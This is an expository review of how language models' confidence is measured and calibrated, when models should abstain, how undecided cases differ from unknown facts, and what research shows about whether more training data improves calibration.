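# Training Data Scale, Calibration and Abstention on Undecided Cases in Language Models

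## Calibration, abstention, undecided cases and what counts as more data

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers first train it on a large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This produces a base model. Most developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which uses instructions, human preferences or graded answers. Researchers can compute a model's confidence in an answer from its output probabilities. They can also prompt an assistant to state its confidence in words or numbers, which is called verbalised confidence.

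A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. It abstains well if it withholds a definite answer when none is warranted and gives one otherwise. Developers have improved language models largely by training bigger ones on more text, but it is not obvious whether more text makes models better calibrated or better at abstaining. This is least clear for inputs that have no settled answer, such as a question with two readings or a skin lesion on which dermatologists disagree.

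### Measuring calibration

If a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on roughly 70% of them. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) states the condition for a classifier, a program that picks one label from a fixed set. For every confidence level c, the proportion of correct predictions among those made with confidence c must equal c. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers and cannot hold for a single uncertain answer. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) explains that a single answer is either right or wrong, so any confidence strictly between 0 and 100% misses the outcome by some amount.

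The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Two older measures score each answer separately. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what occurred. Next-token training minimises log loss, which is why it matters so much to the argument about training data. Both measures are strictly proper scores, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average result only by stating the true probabilities. Log loss penalises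 confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, and Lane notes that it becomes infinite if the forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

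The table applies all of these to three invented models. Each model answers ten questions and gets six right, and the scores are for the event "this answer is right".

| Model | Confidence and results | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all ten (6 right) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| B | 80% on five (4 right), 40% on five (2 right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
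| C | 90% on five (5 right), 50% on five (1 right) | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

Model A has zero ECE because it gives every answer 60% confidence and 60% of its answers are right. It has no discrimination, since identical confidences can't show a user which four answers to throw away. Model C has the worst calibration of the three but does best on everything else. It gave half its answers 90% confidence and got them all right, and gave the other half 50% confidence and got one in five right, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2.

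Lane sets out a decomposition that explains the odd ranking. A strictly proper score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the calibration penalty, resolution measures how far the hit rates at different confidence levels differ from the overall hit rate, and uncertainty depends only on the data. For the Brier score, uncertainty here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three models. Model A has zero reliability and resolution terms, so it scores 0.24. Model B has a resolution of 0.04, so it scores 0 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.20. Model C has a calibration penalty of 0.05 but a resolution of 0.16, so it scores 0.05 − 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.13.

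Model C's fault is also easy to fix. An engineer who knew the hit rates could replace every 90% with 100% and every 50% with 20%. The ECE would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.08, but the AUROC would not change, because the answers would stay in the same order. This kind of relabelling cannot fix Model A. A claim that more training data improves calibration therefore means little if it rests on the ECE alone.

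The ECE also depends on where the researcher cuts the bins. Pavlovic obtains an ECE of 0.104 for nine predictions with five bins, but the same predictions give about 0.18 with ten. Averaging within bins can also hide miscalibration entirely when overconfidence and underconfidence in one bin cancel out. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) adds that no estimator of the squared version of the error, binned or not, can be consistent on finite samples without assumptions about the data. Small differences in ECE between two models may therefore not reflect a real difference in calibration, particularly when the test set is small.

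### When a model should abstain

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, whether by saying "I don't know", asking for clarification or naming what is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition and also counts caveats and partial answers. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, includes refusals of harmful requests, but those depend on values and have little to do with uncertainty. The usual measure is abstention recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. A model that abstained on everything would have perfect recall, so researchers also check precision, the share of its abstentions that were warranted.

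The rule for when to abstain is much older than language models. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1957, and Chow described an optimum rule for rejecting inputs in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). It follows from comparing two expected costs. Suppose that an error costs 4, abstaining costs 1 and a right answer costs nothing. Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. Answering then has an expected cost of

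4 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 4(1 − p),

while abstaining costs 1 whatever happens. Answering is the cheaper choice when 4(1 − p) < 1, which means when p > 0.75. At exactly 0.75 the two come to the same. In general the threshold is 1 minus the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error, so costlier errors push it up and costlier abstentions push it down.

Of the invented models, Model C has the worst ECE but the lowest total penalty under the rule. Model A never reaches 75%, so it abstains ten times for a total penalty of 10. (Answering everything would have brought 16, for four errors.) Model B answers its five 80% questions, gets one wrong and abstains on the rest, for a total of 9. Model C answers its five 90% questions correctly and abstains on the others, for a total of 5. Its miscalibration does no harm here because none of its misstated confidences falls on the wrong side of the threshold.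 *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the general point with a penalty of 0.2 for rejecting and 1 for an error. It is then enough to know that the probability exceeds 0.8, and the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. Miscalibration does harm when it moves answers across the threshold. If Model C had given 80% to its five weak answers, it would have answered all ten questions, for a total penalty of 16.

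Users often cannot put a number on these costs. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, consider two alternatives. The user can cap the expected loss on the questions the system answers and let it answer as many as possible, or fix the share of questions it must answer and minimise the expected loss on those. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, a cut-off on expected loss, though the cap or the fixed share determines the cut-off instead of the costs. When the share is fixed, only discrimination matters, because the system just needs to rank the questions correctly. When the costs are stated, the cut-off is a particular probability, so the model's confidence must be well calibrated at least near that value.

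### Unknown facts and undecided cases

Chow's rule takes p as given, and p presupposes that one answer is right. This is reasonable for many questions. For example, the year a village school opened may be recorded in a county archive and on one obscure web page, but a model may not have learned it. This is an unknown fact, meaning that the question has a settled answer that the particular model does not know. An undecided case is an input whose answer is not fixed, for any of four reasons.

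A question's wording may be ambiguous. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has the answer Tbilisi if the user means the country and Atlanta if the user means the American state. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) propose a strict test, under which a question is ambiguous if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single interpretation. "Where is the Colosseum?" is unambiguous by this test, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct at once. Lee and colleagues relabelled questions from AmbigNQ, an existing collection, and found 206 that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous but that are unambiguous by their test.

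A question may lack the information needed to answer it. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give the dog. The wording is clear, but the dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has left out and any vet would ask for.

Competent annotators may disagree about the correct label. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, cite skin lesions that some dermatologists would class as malignant and others as benign, and pairs of sentences on which readers differ over whether one follows from the other. They regard such disagreement as a feature of the task and not as noise in the labelling. For these inputs the natural target is the annotator distribution, the share of competent annotators who would give each label. If 70% of specialists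 would call a lesion malignant, a calibrated model should give malignant a probability of 70%. A dataset that keeps only the majority label loses that figure. Pavlovic describes a stricter notion of calibration, in which the prediction for each input must match the distribution of human votes on it. Testing this requires many annotations per input.

In other cases, nobody knows the answer. No record survives of what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, and adding detail to the question would not help. A question can leave this class, for example when somebody proves an open conjecture. People then know the answer, and for a model trained earlier it is an ordinary fact missing from the training data.

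These four kinds do not cover every occasion for abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues' benchmark has six scenarios, which they describe as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Two of them fit poorly here. A question built on a false premise calls for a correction, and a question about events after the model's training has a settled answer that the model lacks, so it is a case of an unknown fact.

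The right response differs from case to case. For the village school, the model should say that it does not know, or a developer should add the fact. The model could give both capitals for Georgia, ask for the dog's weight, and report the division of opinion on the lesion. But these cases can be hard to tell apart from the model's answers. A popular method is to sample several answers to one question and treat their spread as a sign of ambiguity. Lee and colleagues object that the spread mixes ambiguity in the input with gaps in what the model has learned. They argue that invented answers can widen the spread on a clear question, and that a model that has not learned one of the readings can give the same answer every time to an ambiguous one. For example, a model that has learned only about the American Georgia would always answer Atlanta.

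For this reason, Wen and colleagues use two separate tests in their scheme, each with its own threshold. The system should abstain if the question scores too low on answerability or if the model's confidence in its answer is too low. It should therefore abstain on the question about the dog even when the model's confidence is high. Older work on classifiers makes a similar distinction. *Classification with Reject Option* separates ambiguity rejection, where the input falls in a region in which the label itself is ambiguous, from novelty rejection, where the input falls in a region with little or no training data. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, calls the two ambiguity abstention and outlier abstention, and compares them with the reasons philosophers discuss for suspending judgment, the neutral attitude between belief and disbelief.

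### What more training can and cannot remove

Novelty is curable by more data and ambiguity, on the face of it, is not. Researchers express this by dividing uncertainty into an epistemic part, which more data or a more capable model can reduce, and an aleatoric part, which neither can. For next-token prediction the division has an exact form. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write X for the context, Y for the next token, p for the true distribution of Y given X, and q for the model's prediction. The average log loss L is then

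L(q) = average of H(p) + average of KL(p ‖ q).

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The average of H(p) is the loss that even a perfect predictor would incur. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting q when the truth is p, and it vanishes only when the two are equal. If the model is fully calibrated, its total loss equals the average entropy of its own predictions, and the same sum becomes

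average of H(q) = H(Y | X) + I(Y; X | q).

The term H(Y | X) is aleatoric, and I(Y; X | q) is epistemic, meaning the information about the next token that the context contains but the model's prediction does not capture.

Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.9 for half of a set of questions and 0.3 for the other half. A model that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 is calibrated, and its expected log loss is 0.673 (in natural logarithms). A perfect predictor would distinguish the two groups and have a loss of 0.468, which no amount of training could reduce. The difference of 0.205 is epistemic, and training could remove it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe the extreme case of such a model, which ignores the context and always predicts each token at its overall frequency in the language, and is therefore fully calibrated but practically useless.

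The derivation depends on the model being calibrated. If it isn't, the reducible loss also includes calibration error, so not all of the excess is missing information. To check the size of this error, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 publicly available checkpoints (saved states of a model), which lowered log loss by less than 0.34%. Calibration therefore seems to be a fair approximation for next-token predictions, but this result doesn't show that the same models are calibrated about whether a whole answer is true.

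Uncertainty about an unknown fact is epistemic. Uncertainty from disagreement among competent people or ambiguous wording is aleatoric, and *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) also classifies ambiguous inputs and conflicting annotations this way. Missing information is aleatoric only relative to the question as the user typed it. More training will never reveal the weight of a particular dog, but another message from its owner will, because it changes the input X. Questions that nobody can answer are harder to classify. There may well be a fact of the matter, which suggests epistemic uncertainty, but no existing text contains it, so training on existing text effectively can't reduce the uncertainty.

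Some researchers think the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty suits language models poorly. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls it too crude, but says it may serve as a conceptual foundation. One difficulty is that much of the aleatoric uncertainty about the next token has no bearing on truth. A request for a story has many equally good continuations, and a plain factual answer can be phrased in several ways, so high entropy over tokens need not mean that the answer is in doubt. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* also says the two kinds are hard to separate fully in practice, and treats the ambiguity left in its datasets as negligible. That assumption may be acceptable in a study of unknown facts, but in a study of undecided cases it would exclude the very ambiguity being studied.

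Data can help with undecided cases, because a model can learn the proportions in which people disagree. If 70% of specialists call a lesion malignant and the model puts 95% on malignant, the specialists' disagreement is aleatoric, but the model's error about the size of that disagreement is epistemic, and suitable data could correct it. More training can therefore bring the model's probability q closer to the specialists' proportion p without making the case any less undecided. Whether it does so depends on whether the training data contain the disagreement.

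### Five meanings of data scale

"More data" can refer to at least five quantities, and they need not grow together.

- Pretraining tokens: the amount of text on which developers train the base model, which for recent models runs to trillions of tokens.
- Distinct facts: how many different facts that text contains. A corpus can double in length through paraphrase and reposting without adding one.
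- Repetitions: how often each fact occurs. A fact that occurs exactly once is a singleton, and the number of singletons may rise as the corpus grows, since new text brings new rarities.
- Labelled examples: inputs to which people have attached an answer. The count can grow through more inputs or through more annotators for each input, and only the latter measures directly how far people disagree about a given one.
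- Post-training examples: the instructions, preference judgments and graded answers that developers use after pretraining. They may or may not include cases in which the desired response is to abstain.

Different kinds of additional data help with different problems. For the village school, a model needs at least one page that mentions it, and perhaps several. For the lesion, it needs labels from more than one dermatologist. Another trillion tokens of general text might supply neither, although that would be a very large increase in data by the usual measure.

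### Why comparisons of large and small models rarely isolate data

Most evidence about "scale" comes from testing a small model and a large one, and the larger model has usually also had more text. There is a good economic reason for this. A widely used law, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues restate, gives the loss of a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) trained on D tokens as

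L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β,

where E is the irreducible loss and a, b, α and β are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Model size and data have separate terms. But if the two exponents are about equal, a developer who wants the lowest loss for a given computing budget should increase N and D in proportion. In a series of models built this way, parameters and tokens rise in step, and no comparison within the series can show which of them did the work.

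Real model families are less tidy. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained the versions with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion tokens respectively, so the largest model has 27 times the parameters of the smallest and was trained on 7 times the data. All four also learned from another model's output probabilities (distillation), not from raw text alone. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) reports that the papers on Llama and Qwen, two widely used families with downloadable weights, leave it unclear whether the smaller models were trained on the full dataset used for the flagship ones.

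Comparisons across families are worse still because they mix size with differences in training data, tokeniser (the component that cuts text into tokens) and architecture, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out. That paper bases its own claims about size on tests within families. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) goes further by comparing models of several sizes from one family at the same training step. Every size processes about 2 million tokens per step, so the models had seen equal amounts of text. The study counted neurons of a certain type and did not measure calibration. The count followed a regular law in model size, but no comparable law in the number of training tokens at a fixed size. An ordinary comparison of small and large models could have led a reader to attribute this effect of size to the data.

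Measuring the effect of training data requires the reverse experiment, in which model size stays fixed and only the data change. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues warn against using saved checkpoints from a single training run for this purpose in the public model families they used, because the learning rate, which sets how far each step adjusts the model, also changes during a run. A checkpoint from halfway through is therefore not equivalent to a finished model trained on half the text. To vary only the data, they had to train their own small models.

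Post-training also makes the effect of data scale harder to isolate. People use assistants, and most benchmarks test them, but developers seldom publish enough about the instructions and preferences used in post-training for anyone to hold those constant. Kirichenko and colleagues report that scale has almost no effect on abstention, but their evidence on size compares Llama assistants of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Their finding therefore concerns parameter count in post-trained models, and the effect of more pretraining text on a model of fixed size remains an open question.

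### Three views

Researchers disagree about what more training does. Some hold that next-token training by itself produces calibration and that more of it improves calibration, because log loss is a strictly proper score and every improvement in it brings the model's probabilities closer to the true ones. Others hold that scale does not make models abstain, whatever it does for their accuracy, so even very large models keep answering questions that have no definite answer. A third view is that abstention depends mainly on how developers and benchmarks score answers. If a test scores "I don't know" the same as a mistake, Chow's threshold falls to zero and guessing is always the best policy. On this view, no amount of data will produce abstention in a model that developers have trained and selected under such a test.

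## The view that more next-token training yields better calibration

Developers do not add a term to a base model's training loss to reward calibration. The argument for expecting calibration anyway begins with the fact that log loss is a strictly proper score, so a model with the lowest possible loss would be calibrated. This is weak on its own, because no real model gets close to the lowest possible loss. Proponents therefore also need a reason to expect calibration from an imperfect model, and they have had a good one since 2023.

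### Why training should remove miscalibration

Suppose a model answers many yes-or-no questions with 70% confidence and gets 60% of them right. There is a cheap repair, which is to replace 70% with 60% wherever it occurs. This takes no new knowledge about any of the questions, and the model still can't tell which answers are wrong. But it lowers the loss. At 70% confidence the average log loss on these questions is

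−(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) = 0.696,

and at 60% it is 0.673, a saving of about 3%. Training is a search for changes that lower log loss, and this is one of the simplest changes available. If training has gone on long enough to use up the easy improvements, the gap between 70% and 60% should be gone.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) made this argument exact in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* For every strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule for replacing its stated probabilities with others lowers its expected loss. When a calibrated model gives events a probability of 70%, they happen 70% of the time, and a strictly proper loss is lowest at exactly that figure, so any change raises the expected loss. If the model is not calibrated, some stated probability differs from the true frequency, and replacing it with that frequency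 lowers the loss. A model that no such rule can improve is called locally loss optimal. The condition is local because it compares the model only with relabelled versions of itself, so a model can meet it while its loss is still far above the minimum.

A neural network can't easily carry out an arbitrary relabelling, such as one that turns 70% into 60% but 71% into 95%, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for corrections that vary gradually with the stated probability. They measure calibration with the smooth calibration error, which, unlike the ECE, doesn't group predictions into bins. For the squared loss, the square of this error is at most the amount the best gradual correction would lower the loss. For example, if no gradual correction could lower the loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

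Błasiok and colleagues acknowledge that the step from this theorem to real networks is a heuristic. A few extra layers could compute a gradual correction, so if such a correction would lower the loss appreciably, a developer could achieve this by adding layers and training a little longer. They expect the best models to have no such easy gains left. They also prove that an idealised training procedure produces calibrated models. This procedure finds the best possible trade-off between loss and complexity within a family of models that includes the corrected versions. The hypothesis that ordinary training behaves like this procedure is unproved.

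The argument fails for models that cannot represent the correction. According to the user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used software library, logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it minimises log loss directly. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample. Half the cases are negative, with a measurement x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive case is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression fits a smooth S-shaped curve, which keeps rising between −1 and 1 even though the true probability is constant there. At x = 0.9 it predicts well over 50%, when the true probability is 50%. A constant prediction of 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but logistic regression moves away from it because that lowers the log loss. Minimising a proper loss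 can therefore make calibration worse if the model is too simple. Large neural networks are much more flexible, so this failure is less of a worry for them.

### What more data contributes

The theorem is about the loss on new cases, but training lowers the loss on the training set. With a small dataset, the two losses can diverge. A network that has memorised every training label lowers its training loss by moving its confidence towards 100%, and it will then be overconfident on new cases. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated. Current models learn from so much data that lowering the training loss is effectively the same as lowering the loss on new cases. Błasiok and colleagues give the example of a language model that goes through its training text only once.

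In the theory, more data improves calibration most directly by closing the gap between training loss and test loss. Once that gap has closed, more data will not improve calibration in this way. The log loss will probably keep falling, but the fall can come entirely from better discrimination. For example, the model in the previous section that gave "yes" 60% on every question was already calibrated and could improve only by telling the two groups of questions apart. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' recalibration test is consistent with this, since it showed very little miscalibration left for more data to remove.

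### Early evidence

Before language models became general assistants, researchers mostly pretrained a network on text and then fine-tuned it on labelled examples of one task. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested two such networks, BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in hidden words. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, spotting paraphrases and choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence. On test examples from the same source as the fine-tuning data, the ECE was between 1.8 and 2.7 percentage points, and RoBERTa had the lower ECE on all three tasks.

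Desai and Durrett list both networks at 110 million parameters, so size does not explain the difference. They credit RoBERTa's more robust pretraining, which used a larger corpus but also more training steps and a different way of hiding words, so the comparison can't show how much the extra text contributed.

Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar material. Desai and Durrett tested the networks that had learned to choose continuations on HellaSWAG, a harder collection designed to defeat the shortcuts such models use. The ECE rose to about 12 points for both, still lower than the 20 and 40 points of two older networks without this kind of pretraining. Training RoBERTa on softened labels, which discourage extreme confidence, cut its ECE on HellaSWAG to 2.1 points but raised it on the familiar test from 1.8 to 8.8. The softened labels seem to have made the model less confident on both tests.

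In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that base models trained on next-token prediction are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where the probability of a single letter gives the confidence in the whole answer. They also found that calibration improves with model size. This is probably the best-known evidence for the view that more training brings better calibration, but it is weak support for a claim about data because the improvement was with size and the evidence came from a single series of models.

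### Calibration of free-text answers

Most questions are open-ended rather than multiple-choice. A model asked for the capital of Australia may write "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or a full sentence, so no single token's probability gives its confidence in the answer. There was no obvious reason to expect calibration here, since training scores tokens rather than meanings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base models are calibrated on open-ended questions as well, and extended the argument from local loss optimality to explain why.

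Nakkiran and colleagues prompt the model with five worked examples and a question, then sample 50 answers, drawing each token according to the model's own probabilities. For non-mathematical questions, a second language model groups the answers that mean the same thing. The confidence is the share of samples in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group matches the reference answer. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Canberra, 11 mean Sydney and 4 mean Melbourne, the model's answer is Canberra with 70% confidence. They did this for up to 10,000 questions per dataset and compared confidence with accuracy, using a smoothed version of the ECE.

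The theory again depends on whether an easy correction could lower the loss. Suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of 70% on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. The correction multiplies the probability of every wording of the leading answer by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The factor here is 0.643, because 0.7 × 0.643 = 0.45, and 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated on its leading answers if and only if no correction of this kind lowers its log loss.

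But a language model generates one token at a time, so it has to apply the correction from the first token onwards. To make "Canberra" answers less likely overall, it must estimate at each token how likely it is to end up with that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could compute the corrected token probabilities if these estimates were available. Their condition for calibration is therefore that the model must be able to predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts generating one, even if it cannot identify the correct answer. This is easy for the capital of Australia but hard for a long calculation whose result depends on the intermediate steps.

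Calibration is provably equivalent to local loss optimality, but the argument also assumes that a base model has no easily learned correction left. Only weaker versions of this assumption have been proved.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition directly on five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights, and trained it to produce the model's eventual answer straight from the question. The targets were the model's own sampled answers, right or wrong. The test used school arithmetic questions and three styles of answer: a word or phrase, a full sentence, and step-by-step reasoning. Where the adapter could predict the answers well, the original model tended to be well calibrated. Calibration was poor for the reasoning answers and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers. This is good evidence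 for the mechanism, because the adapter indicated where calibration would fail even though its training didn't use the correct answers. However, the test covered only fifteen combinations of model and answer style on one dataset.

### Where calibration breaks down

The main experiments cover over 650 combinations of model, answer style and dataset. The models come from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and range from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The four datasets are GSM8K (school math word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level math), TriviaQA (trivia questions) and SimpleQA (factual questions that its makers chose to be hard for models).

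Nakkiran and colleagues predicted that base models would be calibrated when they answer directly, and nearly all were, on all four datasets. Calibration was similar whether the answer was a single word or a sentence. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. They get many more questions wrong than large models do, but their confidence is correspondingly lower.

They also predicted that post-training could break calibration, because their argument applies only to models trained on log loss, and reinforcement learning maximises a reward instead. Many of the post-trained assistants were miscalibrated, typically through overconfidence. The cleanest comparison uses three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned on log loss to imitate example responses were fairly well calibrated. Further training on preferences between pairs of responses (a method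 called DPO) made the calibration error much larger. This suggests that the change of objective causes the miscalibration, since teaching the model to follow instructions left calibration largely intact. However, the comparison covers only one model, and the theory gives no reason why every form of reinforcement learning must have this effect. Some researchers have added calibration to the reward.

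The remaining prediction was that chain-of-thought reasoning could make even a base model miscalibrated, because the model cannot predict its answer before working through the problem. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident on both mathematical datasets. Their sampled solutions to a GSM8K problem often ended in different numbers, but the most common number was almost always right, so a model might have 60% confidence in answers that are right nearly every time. The same models were calibrated on these problems when they had to answer immediately, so the mathematics itself is not the cause. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems.

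These failures limit the practical value of the result. The strongest evidence for calibration concerns base models that answer without reasoning first, which few people outside research use. Most people use post-trained assistants, many of which reason before answering.

### Whether calibration keeps improving with scale

Nakkiran and colleagues' results support the claim that next-token training produces calibration, but not the claim that more of it produces better calibration. Lacking published training details, the researchers used accuracy as a rough proxy for scale. Among base models that answered directly, they found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. They note that this differs from the earlier multiple-choice results, which used a different notion of confidence.

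The two findings can be reconciled. Small models may have trouble with the multiple-choice format itself, and larger ones may handle it better. The free-text models may also have been so well calibrated already that they had little room to improve. In either case, calibration would improve with scale early on and then stop improving. The accuracy comparison can't settle this, because it doesn't separate the effects of model size, data and training methods.

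In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, with two phrasings of the instructions, and took the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. Most of the models were clearly overconfident. The correlation between accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) was −0.21, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.47), but accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Falcon 7B, the weakest model, got 29% of the questions right and had an AUROC of 0.52, so its confidence was almost useless for spotting errors. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest, got 87% right and had an AUROC of 0.86.

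Plaut and colleagues conclude that discrimination will improve as models become more capable but calibration will not, as long as developers keep fine-tuning in the same way. The first prediction is well supported. The second is less certain because the study covers only 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −0.21 runs from roughly −0.67 to 0.36, which is consistent with a fairly strong tendency for better models to be better calibrated. The study does show that high accuracy did not guarantee good calibration.

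Better discrimination is still valuable when a model is poorly calibrated. Plaut and colleagues also ran a test in which a right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned nothing and a wrong answer lost 1 or 2 points. Under Chow's rule, a calibrated model should answer when its confidence is above 50% if a wrong answer loses 1 point, and above 67% if it loses 2. Because the models were overconfident, these cut-offs would have let through too many wrong answers. Plaut and colleagues instead used 20 questions with known answers to choose a cut-off. This improved the scores substantially under both penalties, so the confidence values still contained useful information even though post-training had distorted them.

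*The Origins of Stochasticity* infers from tests of two sizes of Qwen3 and two sizes of Llama 3.2 that larger models tend to be better calibrated. In each family, the larger model was generally more accurate and had lower average uncertainty, a pattern the paper calls an empirical scaling law. The paper measures uncertainty with four methods based on how far sampled answers agree, one of which, BSDetector, also asks the model to judge its own answer.

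The inference does not follow, because average uncertainty measures only confidence, while calibration also depends on accuracy. Suppose a small model has an average confidence of 55% and gets 50% of its answers right, while a larger one has an average confidence of 90% and gets 60% right. The larger model is less uncertain and more accurate, but its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 points, compared with 5 for the small model. Two sizes per family are also too few to establish a scaling law.

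The paper's own calibration measurements are mixed. The table shows the ECE, in percentage points, for the smaller and then the larger model when they answered without reasoning first.

| Method | Qwen3 1.7B → 4B, TriviaQA | Qwen3 1.7B → 4B, GSM8K | Llama 3.2 1B → 3B, TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 1B → 3B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 66.2 → 51.2 | 91.6 → 84.1 | 45.3 → 30.6 | 57.0 → 59.3 |
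| EigV | 50.3 → 37.8 | 83.3 → 72.5 | 35.8 → 26.9 | 38.1 → 41.4 |
| NumSet | 67.3 → 44.5 | 93.3 → 85.7 | 36.2 → 27.7 | 38.4 → 41.5 |
| BSDetector | 57.4 → 45.5 | 39.2 → 44.3 | 15.7 → 12.3 | 33.9 → 36.0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) fell in eleven of the sixteen comparisons and rose in five, including all four for Llama on GSM8K. On trivia the larger models look better calibrated because their ECE is lower. Their lower uncertainty is not evidence of this, since a model can be certain and wrong. For example, the smaller Qwen3 model had an ECE of 91.6 on GSM8K under semantic entropy, which means that its samples agreed almost completely and were almost always wrong. All of these comparisons also vary the number of parameters, so they can't isolate the effect of more text.

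### Undecided cases and abstention

Even if the argument from local loss optimality is correct, it guarantees much less for undecided cases than for questions in general. Calibration is an average, so a model can be badly miscalibrated on a small group of questions and still be well calibrated overall. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each of its answers on 1,000 questions, of which 950 are clear and 50 have two readings. It answers 785 of the clear questions correctly, but picks the reading the user meant on only 15 of the ambiguous ones. It is right on 800 of the 1,000 questions, so its ECE is zero, even though it is right on only 30% of the ambiguous ones.

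Lowering the confidence on those 50 questions to 30% would reduce the log loss on each by about 0.58. But if such questions made up one in ten thousand training examples, the average reduction across all examples would be only about 0.00006. The model would also have to recognise which questions need the correction. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that a model should be calibrated on two groups of questions at once if it can easily tell which group a question belongs to. Trivia is easy to tell from arithmetic, but "What is the capital of Georgia?" is much harder to tell from "What is the capital of Armenia?", because the model must know that Georgia is both a country and a US state to recognise that the first question is ambiguous.

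Their result also covers only the probability of the leading answer, but the whole distribution matters for questions on which competent people disagree. If specialists split 60%, 30% and 10% over three diagnoses, a model could get the 60% right and still divide the remaining 40% wrongly. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect next-token training to calibrate the whole distribution, because there are too many possible corrections for a model to learn.

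The argument also applies only to questions like those in the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Log loss rewards a model for predicting what people write, so when many people confidently repeat a mistake, a model can lower its loss by repeating it too. Training on more text of the same kind would not correct this.

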